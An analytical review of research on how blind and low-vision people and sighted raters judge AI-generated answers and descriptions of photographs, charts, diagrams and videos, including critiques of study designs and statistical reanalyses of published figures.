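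Models also still differ in how confident they sound when they are wrong. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) looked at multiple-choice questions that a model got right from enlarged pieces of a photograph but wrong from the whole photograph, which suggests that it had lost a detail. Two Claude models and two Gemini models answered that they could not tell in about half of these cases. The Gemini models stated a confidence of 70 or more in all their remaining wrong answers, so 43% to 48% of their cases were confident errors, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models. If blind users still respond to hedging as the 2024 raters did, they may find the more confident models more believable in these cases.

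Photographs by BLV people can also be difficult for models because of blur, framing or rotation. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) shows pictures of household products that sighted people can identify but models struggle with for these reasons. A model should therefore sometimes abstain even when a sighted crowd worker could answer the question.

### What changed besides the image

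The study has four conditions, with two kinds of rater and two levels of access to the image. The comparison between them is not quite clean, because other things changed along with the kind of rater and the level of access.

The most serious problem is that the raters who saw the photograph scored correctness, while the others scored plausibility. Huh and colleagues conclude in their ethics statement that BLV people trust model-generated answers more than sighted people do. But the sighted raters who marked Gemini down were reporting errors they found by looking at the photograph, not rating their trust in the model. A sighted person could, without contradiction, rate an answer as very plausible before seeing the photograph and as incorrect afterwards, and so could a blind person who later learned the truth. The relevance and helpfulness ratings avoid this problem, so they are stronger evidence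 about the effect of the image than the more widely quoted contrast between plausibility and correctness.

The BLV raters who were given the image's content also had only a short caption, which reveals far less than the photograph the sighted raters saw. Sighted crowd workers chose what the captions included and didn't write them to answer the asker's question. Any difference between blind raters with a caption and sighted raters with the photograph could come from their sight, the caption or both. The average plausibility of 0.84 also combines the two BLV groups, so it can't show whether a caption made raters more sceptical.

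Another limit is the three-point scale. The average of 0.84 and the standard deviation of 0.28 are enough to estimate how the plausibility ratings were distributed, assuming that the standard deviation describes individual ratings. Suppose marks of 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of ratings at each mark. Then:

- From the mean, p₂/2 + p₃ = 0.84.
- From the mean and the standard deviation, p₂/4 + p₃ = 0.84² + 0.28² = 0.784.

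Subtracting the second equation from the first gives p₂ ≈ 0.22, and so p₃ ≈ 0.73 and p₁ ≈ 0.05. Nearly three quarters of the ratings were therefore "very plausible". The team doesn't explain how it converted the marks, but dividing them by three instead would give a similar share, about 75%. A rater who had given "very" to one answer couldn't rate the next one higher, even if she believed it more. BLV raters may therefore have had preferences among the three sources that they couldn't express on such a short scale.

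Raters also received the answers in different ways. The answers were in a spreadsheet, and researchers read them aloud to BLV participants who couldn't use it with a screen reader. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, an average GPT-4V answer takes 29 seconds to hear and an average Gemini answer takes six. A sighted rater can skim the longer answer and skip its closing advice. This may partly explain why BLV raters were less tolerant of extra detail. The setup partly resembles daily life, where many BLV people also listen to answers, but there they can usually speed up the voice or stop it. Having a researcher read the answer may also have made a false one sound more authoritative, or made people more reluctant to criticise it. The paper does not state how many participants needed this help.

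### A survey in which longer answers seemed more relevant

Before the main study, Huh and colleagues surveyed eight blind or low-vision people about the crowd's original short answers and the expert describers' long ones. The long answers scored higher on all four measures, averaging 2.6 out of 3 for relevance (against 2.18 for the short ones), 2.65 for helpfulness (against 1.93), 2.68 for plausibility (against 2.38) and 2.7 for clarity (against 1.92). Participants also preferred the long answer in 75% of the comparisons.

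The survey and the main study compared answers of different lengths, which may explain why their results look opposite. In the main study, BLV raters found Gemini's answers, which were about a sentence long, more relevant than GPT-4V's longer ones. The short answers in the survey were the crowd's, at only a word or two, and they were compared with the experts' answers, which were still shorter than the GPT-4V answers that raters complained about in the main study. Both results could hold if relevance rises as an answer grows from a word or two to a few sentences, and then falls as it fills up with things nobody asked about.

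The content of the extra words may matter more than their number. The experts added information beyond the question almost as often as GPT-4V did, but they were much less likely to include general knowledge from outside the image or to comment on blur when the question was answerable. The crowd's short answers also included many bare replies of "unanswerable" or "unsuitable". If these were about as common in the survey as in the full dataset, more than a third of its short answers contained no information about the photograph, and almost any expert reply would have seemed more relevant.

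The survey participants made an exception for questions about a single attribute, ranking the short answer higher for "What is the color of this t-shirt?" This matches the complaint in the main study about hearing a shirt's surroundings described, so the two groups of BLV raters seem to have wanted much the same thing. The idea that relevance peaks at a middle length is still a guess, because the survey had only eight participants and a different writer produced each length of answer. But the results suggest that an evaluator should not expect one ideal length to suit both a colour question and a request to read a packet.

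### Sighted raters without the image

Hiding the photograph from sighted raters is the easiest way to make their position more like a blind user's. The study is valuable here because sighted raters without the image and BLV raters without a caption had the same information and used the same criteria, so any real difference between them must come from something other than the photograph.

Huh and colleagues conclude that such sighted raters are "not a strong proxy for BLV preferences". For example, they report that BLV raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible, and extraneous details less relevant, than sighted raters did. In their conference poster, they drop the condition about the image and state more broadly that sighted people's evaluation is not a strong proxy for blind people's.

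The evidence is stronger for relevance than for plausibility. In the interviews, BLV raters explained which details they found useless and why, and the preference for short answers to narrow questions had already appeared in the survey. For plausibility, the ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and the averages for sighted raters without the image appear only in a chart. Without a statistical test between the groups, it is hard to tell how much more sceptical these raters were, or whether another ten would have been sceptical at all. They agreed with the BLV raters in ranking Gemini last overall.

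So the study gives good reason to doubt that hiding the image makes a sighted person rate relevance as a blind person would, but it doesn't measure the size of the remaining difference. The remarks about blur suggest one reason for that difference. BLV raters often took blurry photographs, so they were tired of hearing that a photograph was blurry. A sighted rater who reads the same comment in a spreadsheet may find it considerate and informative, whether or not she can see the picture.

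## Experiments that withhold the image from sighted raters

Like Huh and colleagues' study, two other studies had people judge text about an image they could not see. Kreiss and colleagues measured how closely sighted people's ratings follow those of BLV people, and a more recent study counted how often people who could not see the image believed a wrong answer.

### The same description, rated twice

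Kreiss and colleagues had sighted people rate image descriptions before and after seeing the image. Screen readers convert such descriptions into speech or braille in place of the picture. The descriptions did not answer questions, but each image had a context. The researchers placed each of 18 images in three Wikipedia articles. A photograph of a church, for example, illustrated the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Crowd workers who could see the image and the article wrote 272 descriptions, which averaged 25 words.

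Fifty-nine sighted people read an article and an image description, then answered five questions on a five-point scale. The questions covered how good the description was overall, how well they could imagine the image, how well the description captured relevant information, how much irrelevant information it added, and how well the image seemed to fit the article. They then saw the image and answered every question again except the one about imagining it. They could see their first ratings while giving the second ones.

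Sixteen blind or low-vision people rated 68 of the descriptions, with four people rating each one. They had the article but not the image. Seven were totally blind, and only one had what they described as low vision. The others were nearly blind or could perceive only light.

Kreiss and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each description and calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was significant for every question. It was about 0.5 for overall quality, imagining the image and irrelevance, and above 0.6 for relevance. For overall quality, relevance and irrelevance, the correlations were only about 2% lower after the sighted raters had seen the image. The researchers concluded that seeing it made no qualitative difference.

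A correlation of 0.5 means that one group's averages account for a quarter of the variation in the other's. The real agreement may be closer, because an average of four people's ratings is noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of averages. The paper does not report these reliabilities, but if both were, for example, 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be corrected to 0.71. With only 68 descriptions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.5 is also wide, running from about 0.30 to 0.66.

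Seeing the image made little difference except on the question about fit, where the correlation between sighted and BLV ratings fell from 0.82 before the sighted raters saw the image to 0.67 afterwards. At first, both groups had to work out from the same words whether the picture suited the article, but the sighted raters could then look at the picture itself.

Raters could still see their first ratings after the image was shown, which probably made the other differences smaller. Someone who sees that she has just given a description four points may leave the rating alone unless the image gives her a clear reason to change it. A separate group that saw the image from the start would have shown how much of the stability came from this tendency.

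### False descriptions and the effect of length

Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *ContextRef*, repeated the procedure with 204 descriptions that Wikipedia editors had written. They collected 768 sets of ratings, about four per description, and raters could again see their first answers. The study had no BLV group. The researchers describe the participants as mainly young, tech-savvy and non-blind.

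They also discarded the work of 190 of their 358 participants. Everyone rated one description that exactly copied the image's caption, and the researchers excluded anyone who gave it 3 or more out of 5 for adding information missing from the caption and article. The check is sensible, but it means the results come from the more careful half of an online crowd. Evaluators who recruit from the same source without checking attention will probably get worse data.

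At least one rater reported a possible error in 25 of the descriptions (12%), and more than half of the raters did so for six (3%). One complaint was that an aircraft was in the bottom left of the picture, not the bottom right, and another was "This is not a statue". The flagged descriptions received lower ratings than the others after the image appeared, but not before. Because the same people judged the same words both times, this is good evidence that they were checking the text against the image. They lowered these ratings even though they could see their earlier answers. *ContextRef* also reports that automatic scores based on comparing text with image matched the later ratings better than the earlier ones, mainly because of the flagged descriptions.

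Seeing the image can raise a description's average rating as well as lower it. Of the five descriptions whose average ratings changed most, three fell by between 1.7 and 2.3 points when raters saw the images, which were apparently in the wrong articles. The other two rose by 1.3 and 1.7 points.

The two studies' findings on length differ. In the 2022 study, BLV raters gave longer descriptions higher ratings for overall quality, relevance and helping them imagine the image. Length accounted for about 15% of the variation in their overall ratings. Sighted raters' answers to these questions did not correlate significantly with length. Both groups thought that longer descriptions contained more irrelevant material, but the tendency was stronger among sighted raters (a correlation of −0.47, against −0.28 for BLV raters). Kreiss and colleagues point out that popular guidelines recommend short descriptions,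 which may have influenced sighted people's idea of a good description.

In *ContextRef*, however, sighted raters did prefer longer descriptions, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and overall quality. The researchers suggest that the earlier study was too small to detect this preference. That is plausible, because if the true correlation were 0.27, a study of 68 descriptions would fail to detect it at the 5% significance level about four times in ten.

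The descriptions also differed between the studies. About a fifth of those in *ContextRef* were copies of captions, and two of the lowest rated were "Whitewood, Va." and "Slime performing in 2016". One of the highest rated took more than 60 words to describe a river estuary at sunset. Readers could prefer the estuary description because it is more useful, even if they don't value length itself. The 2022 descriptions came from people who had been asked to make an image accessible, so probably fewer of them were both short and useless. We therefore can't safely conclude that only BLV people value longer descriptions.

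BLV raters in the study by Huh and colleagues complained about extra detail, which seems to conflict with the 2022 result. But the 2022 descriptions were, on average, about a third as long as GPT-4V's answers. A description also has to stand in for the whole picture, whereas someone who asks what colour a shirt is has already said which part matters.

### Why the groups agree in one study and not in another

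Kreiss and colleagues found their correlations encouraging, while Huh and colleagues concluded that sighted raters are a weak proxy for BLV people even without the image. Several differences between the studies could explain most of this conflict, but that is an interpretation, because no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

Most of the descriptions that Kreiss and colleagues used were probably true, because people had written them while looking at the image, so raters who saw the image would have found few errors. If 3% to 12% of the descriptions were false, as the flags in *ContextRef* suggest, and each lost two points when raters saw the image, the average rating would fall by only 0.06 to 0.24 points. If half were false, it would fall by one point. AI answers to VizWiz questions in 2024 were closer to the second case, since fewer than half of Gemini's answers matched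 the crowd's.

A high correlation is also compatible with a large difference in level. The formula for r uses only each rating's distance from its own group's average:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

If BLV raters gave every answer exactly one point more than sighted raters did, the correlation between their scores would be 1. But if a developer released only systems that averaged at least 4 out of 5, a system that averaged 3.5 with sighted raters and 4.5 with BLV raters would pass only with the BLV raters. Huh and colleagues reported specifically that BLV raters found *incorrect* answers more plausible than sighted raters did. A difference confined to incorrect answers would barely affect the correlation in a set that contained few of them.

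Agreement between raters also depends on how much the texts vary in quality. The 2022 descriptions ranged from very poor to very good. Almost anyone can tell a useless description from a careful one, but it is harder to agree on how to rank several decent answers. By the standard formula for range restriction, a correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.35 when the spread of quality is halved. This fits the results of Huh and colleagues, in which every group ranked Gemini last overall but BLV and sighted raters disagreed about which details were worth including.

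Finally, both groups could tell from the Wikipedia article what the description was for. A reader of the article on roofs knows that the roof of the church matters, whether or not she can see it. This may be why relevance had one of the highest correlations. The VizWiz questions came with no such context, so sighted raters had to guess what the asker was trying to do, and their guesses may have differed from those of people who ask such questions themselves.

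If this interpretation is right, sighted raters without the image can help filter out bad texts when everyone knows the purpose. They are less reliable for choosing between two reasonable answers to a blind person's question, or for estimating how many false answers BLV users would believe.

### Judging a model's answer without the image

The descriptions in these experiments were mostly true, but in *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a set of answers in which half were wrong. They asked people who couldn't see the image to decide whether a model's answer was correct, and tested whether an automatic quality score helped.

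The answers came from LLaVA, an open model from 2023 that is now well out of date. The researchers took 100 questions from VizWiz and 100 from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs that call for some general knowledge. The model had got half of each set right and half wrong. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and chose "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". Each condition had 30 participants for each set of questions. Each participant judged ten answers, giving 300 judgements per condition for each set. A timer stopped participants from responding before they had time to read the explanation.

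In one example, the question was what period of the day a photograph showed. The model answered "noon", but the right answer was "afternoon". Its explanation mentioned a clock on a building and shadows that suggested the sun was at its highest. This sounds like evidence, but the explanation doesn't include the time on the clock.

He and colleagues designed two scores to detect this kind of problem:

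- Visual fidelity is the share of visual details in the explanation that a second model confirms by looking at the image. The noon explanation scored 0.50.
- Contrastiveness is how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with all the options. A language model put the support for "noon" at 0.98, for "afternoon" at 0.72 and for "morning" at 0.01, so the score was 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) = 0.57.

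Multiplying the two scores gives a combined score of about 0.29, a sign not to rely on the answer. Some participants saw the combined score, some saw one or both of the separate scores, and some saw only the explanation. Another group saw a random number presented as the AI's confidence.

With only the explanation, participants accepted 60.7% of the wrong answers to the A-OKVQA questions. When they gave a definite judgement, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The combined score raised this accuracy to 70.2% and cut acceptance of wrong answers to 45.3%.

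The random number also cut acceptance of wrong answers, to 50.7%. This reduction was about two-thirds as large as the one from the real score, but accuracy stayed at 59.9%. Discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), which Newman and colleagues used for photographs and trivia claims, show how the two effects differ. The published rates are enough to calculate both measures if "unsure" counts as not accepting the answer.

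| Questions and information shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, explanation only | 78.7% | 60.7% | 0.52 | −0.53 |
| A-OKVQA, random number | 69.3% | 50.7% | 0.49 | −0.26 |
| A-OKVQA, combined score | 81.3% | 45.3% | 1.01 | −0.39 |
| VizWiz, explanation only | 75.3% | 55.3% | 0.55 | −0.41 |
| VizWiz, visual fidelity in words | 78.7% | 42.0% | 1.00 | −0.30 |

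The random number made people more suspicious of every answer, right or wrong, so measuring only how often they accepted wrong answers would have greatly overstated its usefulness. The combined score roughly doubled people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the VizWiz questions, a written list of which details the second model had and had not confirmed worked about as well as the combined score.

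In a follow-up study, participants judged each answer on its own, again after seeing the explanation, and again after seeing a score. Averaged over the seven A-OKVQA groups, the share who were unsure fell from 71% to 24% when the explanation appeared, but accuracy among those who gave a definite judgement rose only from 59% to 60%. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to give a definite judgement without making their judgements much more accurate. BLV raters told Huh and colleagues that detail made answers seem more correct, and people recruited online apparently respond in much the same way when they can't see the image.

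These figures are a limited estimate of what happens to BLV users. The study had no condition with the image, so it can't show how much worse raters did without it. He and colleagues didn't recruit BLV participants, and they write that their scores still need extensive testing with BLV users. They also left out VizWiz questions that the crowd had marked unanswerable, where a made-up answer may be hardest to catch. When an expert checked 20 "wrong" VizWiz answers that had high fidelity scores, three were valid answers that the crowd hadn't given.

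Even so, sighted people without the image accepted more than half of the wrong answers in both sets, which qualifies the idea that they are the sceptical group. Sighted people are easily misled when the image is hidden, whether or not BLV people are misled even more often.

### What a hidden image leaves out

A sighted rater who isn't shown the image doesn't have to pretend not to know what is in it. But a blind person who asks about a photograph still differs from this rater in other ways.

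Unlike a sighted rater, the asker usually took the photograph and, as in the tablet example, probably has the object to hand. Somebody sent VizWiz a picture and asked, "What is in this bottle?" LLaVA answered "spices" and explained that the person holding the bottle was probably seasoning food. The crowd's answer was bacon bits. Someone who can shake or smell the bottle might reject "spices" at once, but a rater who has neither the bottle nor the image has no reason to object. Hiding the image can therefore leave a sighted rater less able to judge the answer than the user she stands in for. In the Wikipedia studies, neither group had taken the picture or could touch what it showed, which may be another reason why their ratings agreed.

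Sighted and BLV raters also differ in how they receive the text. Fifteen of the 16 BLV participants in the 2022 study almost always used a screen reader to browse the web. Most BLV participants spent 1.5 to 2.5 hours on the task, while most sighted participants needed 20 to 30 minutes. These times aren't quite comparable, because the BLV participants also answered five open-ended questions about each description. An evaluator could play the answers aloud to sighted raters, but someone hearing a screen reader for the first time would lack a regular user's skill with it.

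In the 2022 results, BLV raters liked longer descriptions more than sighted raters did, even though longer descriptions take more time to listen to. People may be willing to listen for longer when they learn something they want to know.

He and colleagues also used different incentives. They paid participants ten cents for each correct judgement and deducted ten cents for each incorrect one, though never below zero. "Unsure" earned nothing. To maximise their pay, participants should accept an answer if it is more likely right than wrong and otherwise reject it, because "unsure" never pays better on average than the best guess. This may partly explain why only about 9% of judgements were "unsure" in the condition with just an explanation.

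For a blind user, unlike a rater, the stakes of acting on an answer vary from question to question. Suppose that, compared with not acting, acting on a right answer brings a benefit G and acting on a wrong one does harm L. If p is the probability that the answer is right, acting is worthwhile when pG > (1 − p)L, that is, when p > L / (G + L). With equal stakes, as in the experiment, the threshold is 0.5. If the question is about the dose of a medicine, and a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good, the threshold is 0.9. For the colour of socks, it might be well below 0.5. A rater with ten cents at stake uses the same threshold for both questions, so her acceptance rate doesn't predict how often a user would act on the answer.

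### Lessons from blindfolds

The experience of blindness is the hardest of these differences to reproduce. Researchers could ask sighted raters to imagine being blind, or blindfold them and read the answers aloud. Research on disability simulation, in which people without a disability try everyday activities with a blindfold, earplugs or a wheelchair, gives reasons to be careful.

In *The Perils of Playing Blind*, Silverman reviewed this research and concluded that simulations can increase empathy but also mislead people. Simulations draw attention to the initial shock of *becoming* blind and give little idea of what *being* blind is like. *Stumbling in Their Shoes* (Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven, 2015) reports experiments in which simulating a disability lowered people's opinion of what disabled people can do. According to CU Boulder, where the researchers worked, participants, only some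 of whom had worn blindfolds, filled in questionnaires about how competent blind people are and how competent they themselves would be if they lost their sight.

In *Crip for a day*, Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017) measured people's moods and attitudes before and after disability simulations. In one of their two experiments, 50 undergraduates tried simulations of low vision, hearing impairment and dyslexia. Participants in both experiments felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless afterwards. They also felt warmer towards disabled people, but the researchers found no improvement in their attitudes to interacting with them. The 50 undergraduates also expressed more pity.

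Critics of disability simulations disagree about whether they mislead partly because participants know they can take the blindfold off. *How Disability Simulations Promote Damaging Stereotypes*, an article from the National Federation of the Blind (NFB), argues that a simulation is nothing like a slice of life with a disability, but not for that reason. *Disability Simulations, Perceptions, etc*, from the accessibility site incl.ca, counts it among several problems. Another is that participants lack the skills disabled people have, and the article warns that people who don't know how to use assistive technology may see a barrier where there isn't one. A sighted rater who struggles to follow a screen reader could make this mistake and blame the answer.

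A related problem is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event would affect you. In another NFB article, *The Impact of Disability Simulations*, Silverman uses it to explain sighted people's fear of blindness. She says her own blindness is about as normal to her as being female.

Some kinds of simulation also have defenders. The NFB's *Disability Simulations* explains that Mark Riccobono, the NFB's president, distinguished activities that provoke fear from those that teach useful things about non-visual techniques and accessibility barriers. Silverman told CU Boulder that a better simulation would teach good strategies for adapting to blindness. By that standard, showing raters how a practised user works with a describing app would probably help more than blindfolding them for an hour.

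None of these experiments asked people to rate AI answers, so applying them to raters is speculative. Withholding an image is also much milder than a blindfold and unlikely to frighten anyone. The risk of misjudgement is greatest when raters must imagine what a blind person would want. A rater who pictures blindness as constant confusion may overvalue reassurance, warnings and advice on holding the camera, and assume that more explanation is always kinder. She may also underestimate how quickly a blind person would notice that an answer doesn't match the object in their hand. Judging plausibility requires less imagination, because she can report whether she believes the answer. To judge relevance and helpfulness, she has to imagine another person's needs, and hiding the image gives her no new information about them.

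## Direct comparisons of what blind and sighted people prefer

Hiding the image from sighted raters removes one difference between them and BLV people, but they may still want different things from the same text. Researchers have compared or combined the two groups' preferences for descriptions of charts, diagrams, photographs, streets and videos. Because these studies used descriptions, their results apply only by analogy to answers to VizWiz questions. Most of the AI models that wrote the descriptions are outdated.

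### Facts, patterns and explanations

The clearest comparison is in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021). Lundgard and Satyanarayan collected 2,147 sentences about 50 charts and sorted their content into four levels.

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the chart is built | The vertical axis shows mortality from 0 to 15% |
| 2 | Statistics and comparisons | Mortality is highest among people aged 80 and over |
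| 3 | Patterns that a viewer perceives | Share prices fluctuate but rise overall |
| 4 | Context and explanation | The financial crisis caused the fall in 2008 |

A program with access to the data could produce levels 1 and 2, while levels 3 and 4 depend on what the describer notices and knows. Most of the sentences came from 120 people recruited online, who did not know that blind people might read them. Levels 3 and 4 made up 56% of the sentences, partly because the instructions asked for trends and insights.

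Lundgard and Satyanarayan then had 30 blind and 90 sighted readers rank the content by usefulness. The groups differed significantly in what they ranked as most useful. This is firmer evidence of a difference than the ratings Huh and colleagues collected, because Lundgard and Satyanarayan tested the groups against each other. In *Sightation Counts*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) write that the disagreement is over low-level numerical details and high-level insights such as subjective commentary.

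The general knowledge that GPT-4V added to its answers about photographs resembles Level 4, so blind and sighted people may well disagree about its value too. The analogy is loose because a chart reader wants to understand a dataset, while a VizWiz user often wants a single fact.

Rankings cover only the content that readers are shown. In *What's in an ALT Tag?* (2022), Muehlbradt and Kane recorded what blind people asked for when a sighted person's description left it out. Six pairs, each a blind person and a sighted friend, spouse or roommate, wrote captions together for photographs of outfits, buildings and a trip to Ireland. Each set of photographs had a stated purpose, such as a clothing catalogue. The sighted partner usually described the picture first. The pairs wrote 72 captions, and the blind partners asked 198 questions in the process.

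| What the question was about | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes such as colour, size or shape | 36.3% | "Is it a big egg or no?" |
| Composition of the picture | 18.3% | "What is in the background?" |
| Aesthetics | 11.1% | "Is it a nice place or like old?" |
| Actions and intentions | 10.2% | "Is she posing?" |
| Emotions | 9.0% | "Is it a happy picture?" |
| Guesses, checks for missing details, other | 15.1% | "Do you mean a Fedora?" |

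About a fifth of the questions asked for a judgement of beauty or mood, so these blind people wanted opinions as well as facts. But they were asking someone whose taste they knew. When one woman called an outfit ugly, her husband worked out from her reaction that it was probably "young people stuff". The same opinion from a stranger or an AI model would have told him much less.

Muehlbradt and Kane point out that a blind person can't easily tell how complete a caption is, and a sighted helper may not know what the blind person needs. Captioning in pairs helps with both problems, but the resulting captions don't reflect only blind people's preferences. The sighted partners wrote 69.3% of the text, partly because the shared document was hard to edit with a screen reader.

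Sighted people can also misjudge which requests a blind person would make. An, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions*, studied descriptions meant to help people find their way around streets and buildings in South Korea. They used GPT-4o mini to write requests for each photograph, then had 24 sighted annotators reject the implausible ones. Blind and low-vision (BLV) participants later found most of the requests they saw believable but judged some unlikely, including "I want to cross the street." One said that BLV people would rarely mention a colour in a request. The participants also wanted requests to include the names of shops and buildings, which help them navigate.

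### Length and order

BLV people often ask for brevity. Three BLV teachers independently told Kang and colleagues that a description should be succinct. In An and colleagues' first round of interviews, all six participants said concise descriptions worked well, and one complained that long-winded instructions were harder to follow.

Yet the same participants also wanted enough information. Of the four specific qualities they rated, sufficiency correlated most strongly with their overall score, although the correlation was only 0.33. They seem to have objected to wasted words more than to length itself.

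A video study supports this reading. Li, Padmanabhuni and colleagues (2025), in *VideoA11y*, gave GPT-4V a list of 42 professional guidelines and had it rewrite descriptions written by human novices. Across the whole dataset, the new descriptions averaged 52 words and the originals 20. Forty BLV viewers each compared the two versions for five videos and chose the AI version 180 times out of 200. Twenty-five viewers mentioned its detail as a reason. The BLV raters in the 2022 Wikipedia experiment also preferred longer descriptions. But the novices' descriptions also contained errors and were sometimes confusing, so length can't explain the whole result.

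These studies don't clearly show that sighted people want a different length. But the burden of a long text does differ between the two groups, and sighted writers don't always take that into account. When Muehlbradt and Kane asked their pairs to halve the captions, some sighted partners wrote "black&white" or "rope+plank bridge" without considering how a screen reader would pronounce the symbols. An ampersand shortens the written caption but doesn't save a listener any time if the software reads it as "and".

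When making cuts, the pairs tended to keep descriptions of what people were doing and drop details of landscapes, buildings and accessories. Tastes varied, though. One blind participant had earlier told his partner to add the sunglasses because "those are important".

Almost all the evidence about the order of information in descriptions comes from blind and low-vision people. Several participants in An and colleagues' study wanted every description to follow the same format, with a short overview before the details. Listeners can't glance ahead to find the relevant part, so a predictable order probably helps them more than it helps people reading a page.

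Annotators in Kang and colleagues' study picked the best sentence in each description, and most of their choices came near the beginning or the end. According to the main text, these annotators were sighted, but according to an appendix, they were BLV annotators who had listened to the descriptions. We therefore can't use their choices to compare the two groups.

### Tone and interpretation

The chart readers disagreed about subjective commentary, but BLV people often welcome interpretation when it helps them follow events. One of Li and colleagues' participants praised a description for saying that a man was crying "playfully", because the word changed the meaning of the scene. A strict rule against interpretation would have removed that word. Seven professional describers compared AI descriptions with ones written by trained humans. They found some of the human descriptions too literal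 or bland, and four of them mistook the human descriptions for the AI's.

An and colleagues' participants were less happy with general warnings. They compared descriptions by small open models with versions that GPT-4o mini had revised, and mostly preferred the unrevised ones. The researchers suggest this was because GPT-4o mini tended to add advice such as "Watch out for cars or pedestrians", which several participants disliked. BLV raters made a similar complaint to Huh and colleagues about repeated remarks on blur, but no sighted group rated the descriptions in An and colleagues' study.

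In Muehlbradt and Kane's shortening task, the pairs often cut words such as "seems" and "appears", which unintentionally made the captions sound more factual. For example, a white building that "looks like it belongs in the Middle East" became "Middle-Eastern style". The BLV raters in Huh and colleagues' study trusted hedged answers less, so readers may trust a shortened description more than its writer's knowledge justifies.

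### Sighted teachers' estimates of usefulness

Kang and colleagues' work on school science diagrams comes closest to testing whether sighted people can predict what BLV people will find useful. AI models wrote a plain description of each diagram, working only from the diagram, and a guided one, for which they first wrote questions and answers about the diagram and then used them to decide what to include. In the paper's example, the plain description has 180 words and the guided one 113.

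Three groups assessed the results, and they did different jobs:

| Group | What they did |
|---|---|
| 30 sighted annotators | Chose between descriptions of about 1,000 diagrams and rated their factuality, informativeness, succinctness and diversity |
| 9 sighted teachers at schools for the blind | Rated the same four qualities and estimated how useful each description would be to BLV people |
| 8 BLV teachers at such schools | Rated succinctness, diversity, how interpretive the text was, and its usefulness as a summary, for multiple-choice questions and for open-ended questions |

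The sighted teachers' estimates can therefore be compared with the BLV teachers' own ratings. The next table gives average usefulness out of 5, first for plain descriptions and then for guided ones. The BLV figures are averages of the three usefulness ratings. "Trained" means the researchers had trained the model on preferences drawn from the sighted annotators' work.

| Model | Sighted teachers' estimate | BLV teachers' rating |
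|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.35 → 3.40 | 3.01 → 3.25 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 3.93 → 3.98 | 3.28 → 3.24 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 4.37 → 3.97 | 4.12 → 4.18 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B, trained | 4.34 → 4.50 | 2.68 → 3.39 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, trained | 4.03 → 3.95 | 4.03 → 3.96 |

Blind and sighted people leaned the same way in three of the five comparisons and in opposite directions for the two untrained Qwen models. Kang and colleagues noticed the same disagreement over those two models in their wider set of ratings. Most of the changes are tiny, so a different set of diagrams might have reversed them.

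Sighted teachers expected the untrained 7B model's guided descriptions to be clearly less useful. (Their two usefulness scores repeat the overall averages and may be a copying error, but the other ratings imply a similar fall, from about 4.2 to 3.6.) BLV teachers rated the guided descriptions higher as summaries (4.55, up from 4.15) but lower for multiple-choice questions (4.20, down from 4.40). Sighted teachers gave only one score for usefulness, so they could not have predicted both changes.

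These averages come from very few people. Nearly all the published figures for BLV teachers are consistent with averages of exactly 40 ratings, and each teacher received 40 diagrams, so a whole row may reflect one person's taste. Kang and colleagues also warn against comparing scores across different pairs of descriptions. The fourth row is therefore not good evidence that sighted teachers are generally far more generous.

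BLV teachers also compared descriptions from models trained on sighted feedback with descriptions from untrained models. The average gain for the 2B model was about half a standard deviation. For the 7B model, it was −0.17 without the guided method and 0.01 with it. Sighted feedback thus seems to have improved the weaker model by BLV teachers' standards but done little for the stronger one. As in the earlier experiments, sighted and BLV people seem to agree more easily about poor descriptions than about decent ones.

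### Agreement about video

Li and colleagues also found that sighted and BLV people preferred the same descriptions. They had 150 sighted people rate descriptions of 150 videos for how descriptive, objective, accurate and clear they were, and 40 BLV viewers rate descriptions of ten of the dataset's videos. Both groups gave GPT-4V's guided descriptions significantly higher scores than the novices' on all four qualities. For clarity, the BLV viewers' average scores on a ten-point scale were 8.36 for GPT-4V and 5.29 for the novices.

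But the novices' descriptions were easy to beat. For a harder comparison, four accessibility researchers carefully described 47 videos, following the same 42 guidelines. Another 47 sighted people rated these descriptions and the AI's, and the ratings differed significantly only on clarity, where the AI scored higher. The professional describers preferred the AI's description for 33 of the 47 videos. No BLV viewers took part in this comparison, so we don't know whether they would have agreed with the sighted evaluators when both descriptions were good. We also can't compare how strongly sighted and BLV people preferred the AI's descriptions to the novices', because the sighted raters read the descriptions and used a five-point scale, while the BLV viewers listened to them.

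The BLV viewers also rated the AI descriptions 8.09 for accuracy and the novices' 5.59. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that the AI was accurate, and argue that BLV viewers are quick to notice when a description conflicts with the soundtrack. But the soundtrack only reveals some errors, such as a barking dog described as silent, and not purely visual ones, such as the wrong colour for a shirt.

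*Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked sighted and blind or low-vision (BLV) people to judge different aspects of audio description, the spoken narration that fits into pauses in a video's soundtrack. Eight sighted raters watched 42 videos and checked, among other things, whether the narration was accurate and well timed. Seven BLV participants judged whether it made sense and was pleasant to listen to. Each heard four videos twice, once with professional narration and once with narration by Gemini 2.5 Flash, without knowing which was which.

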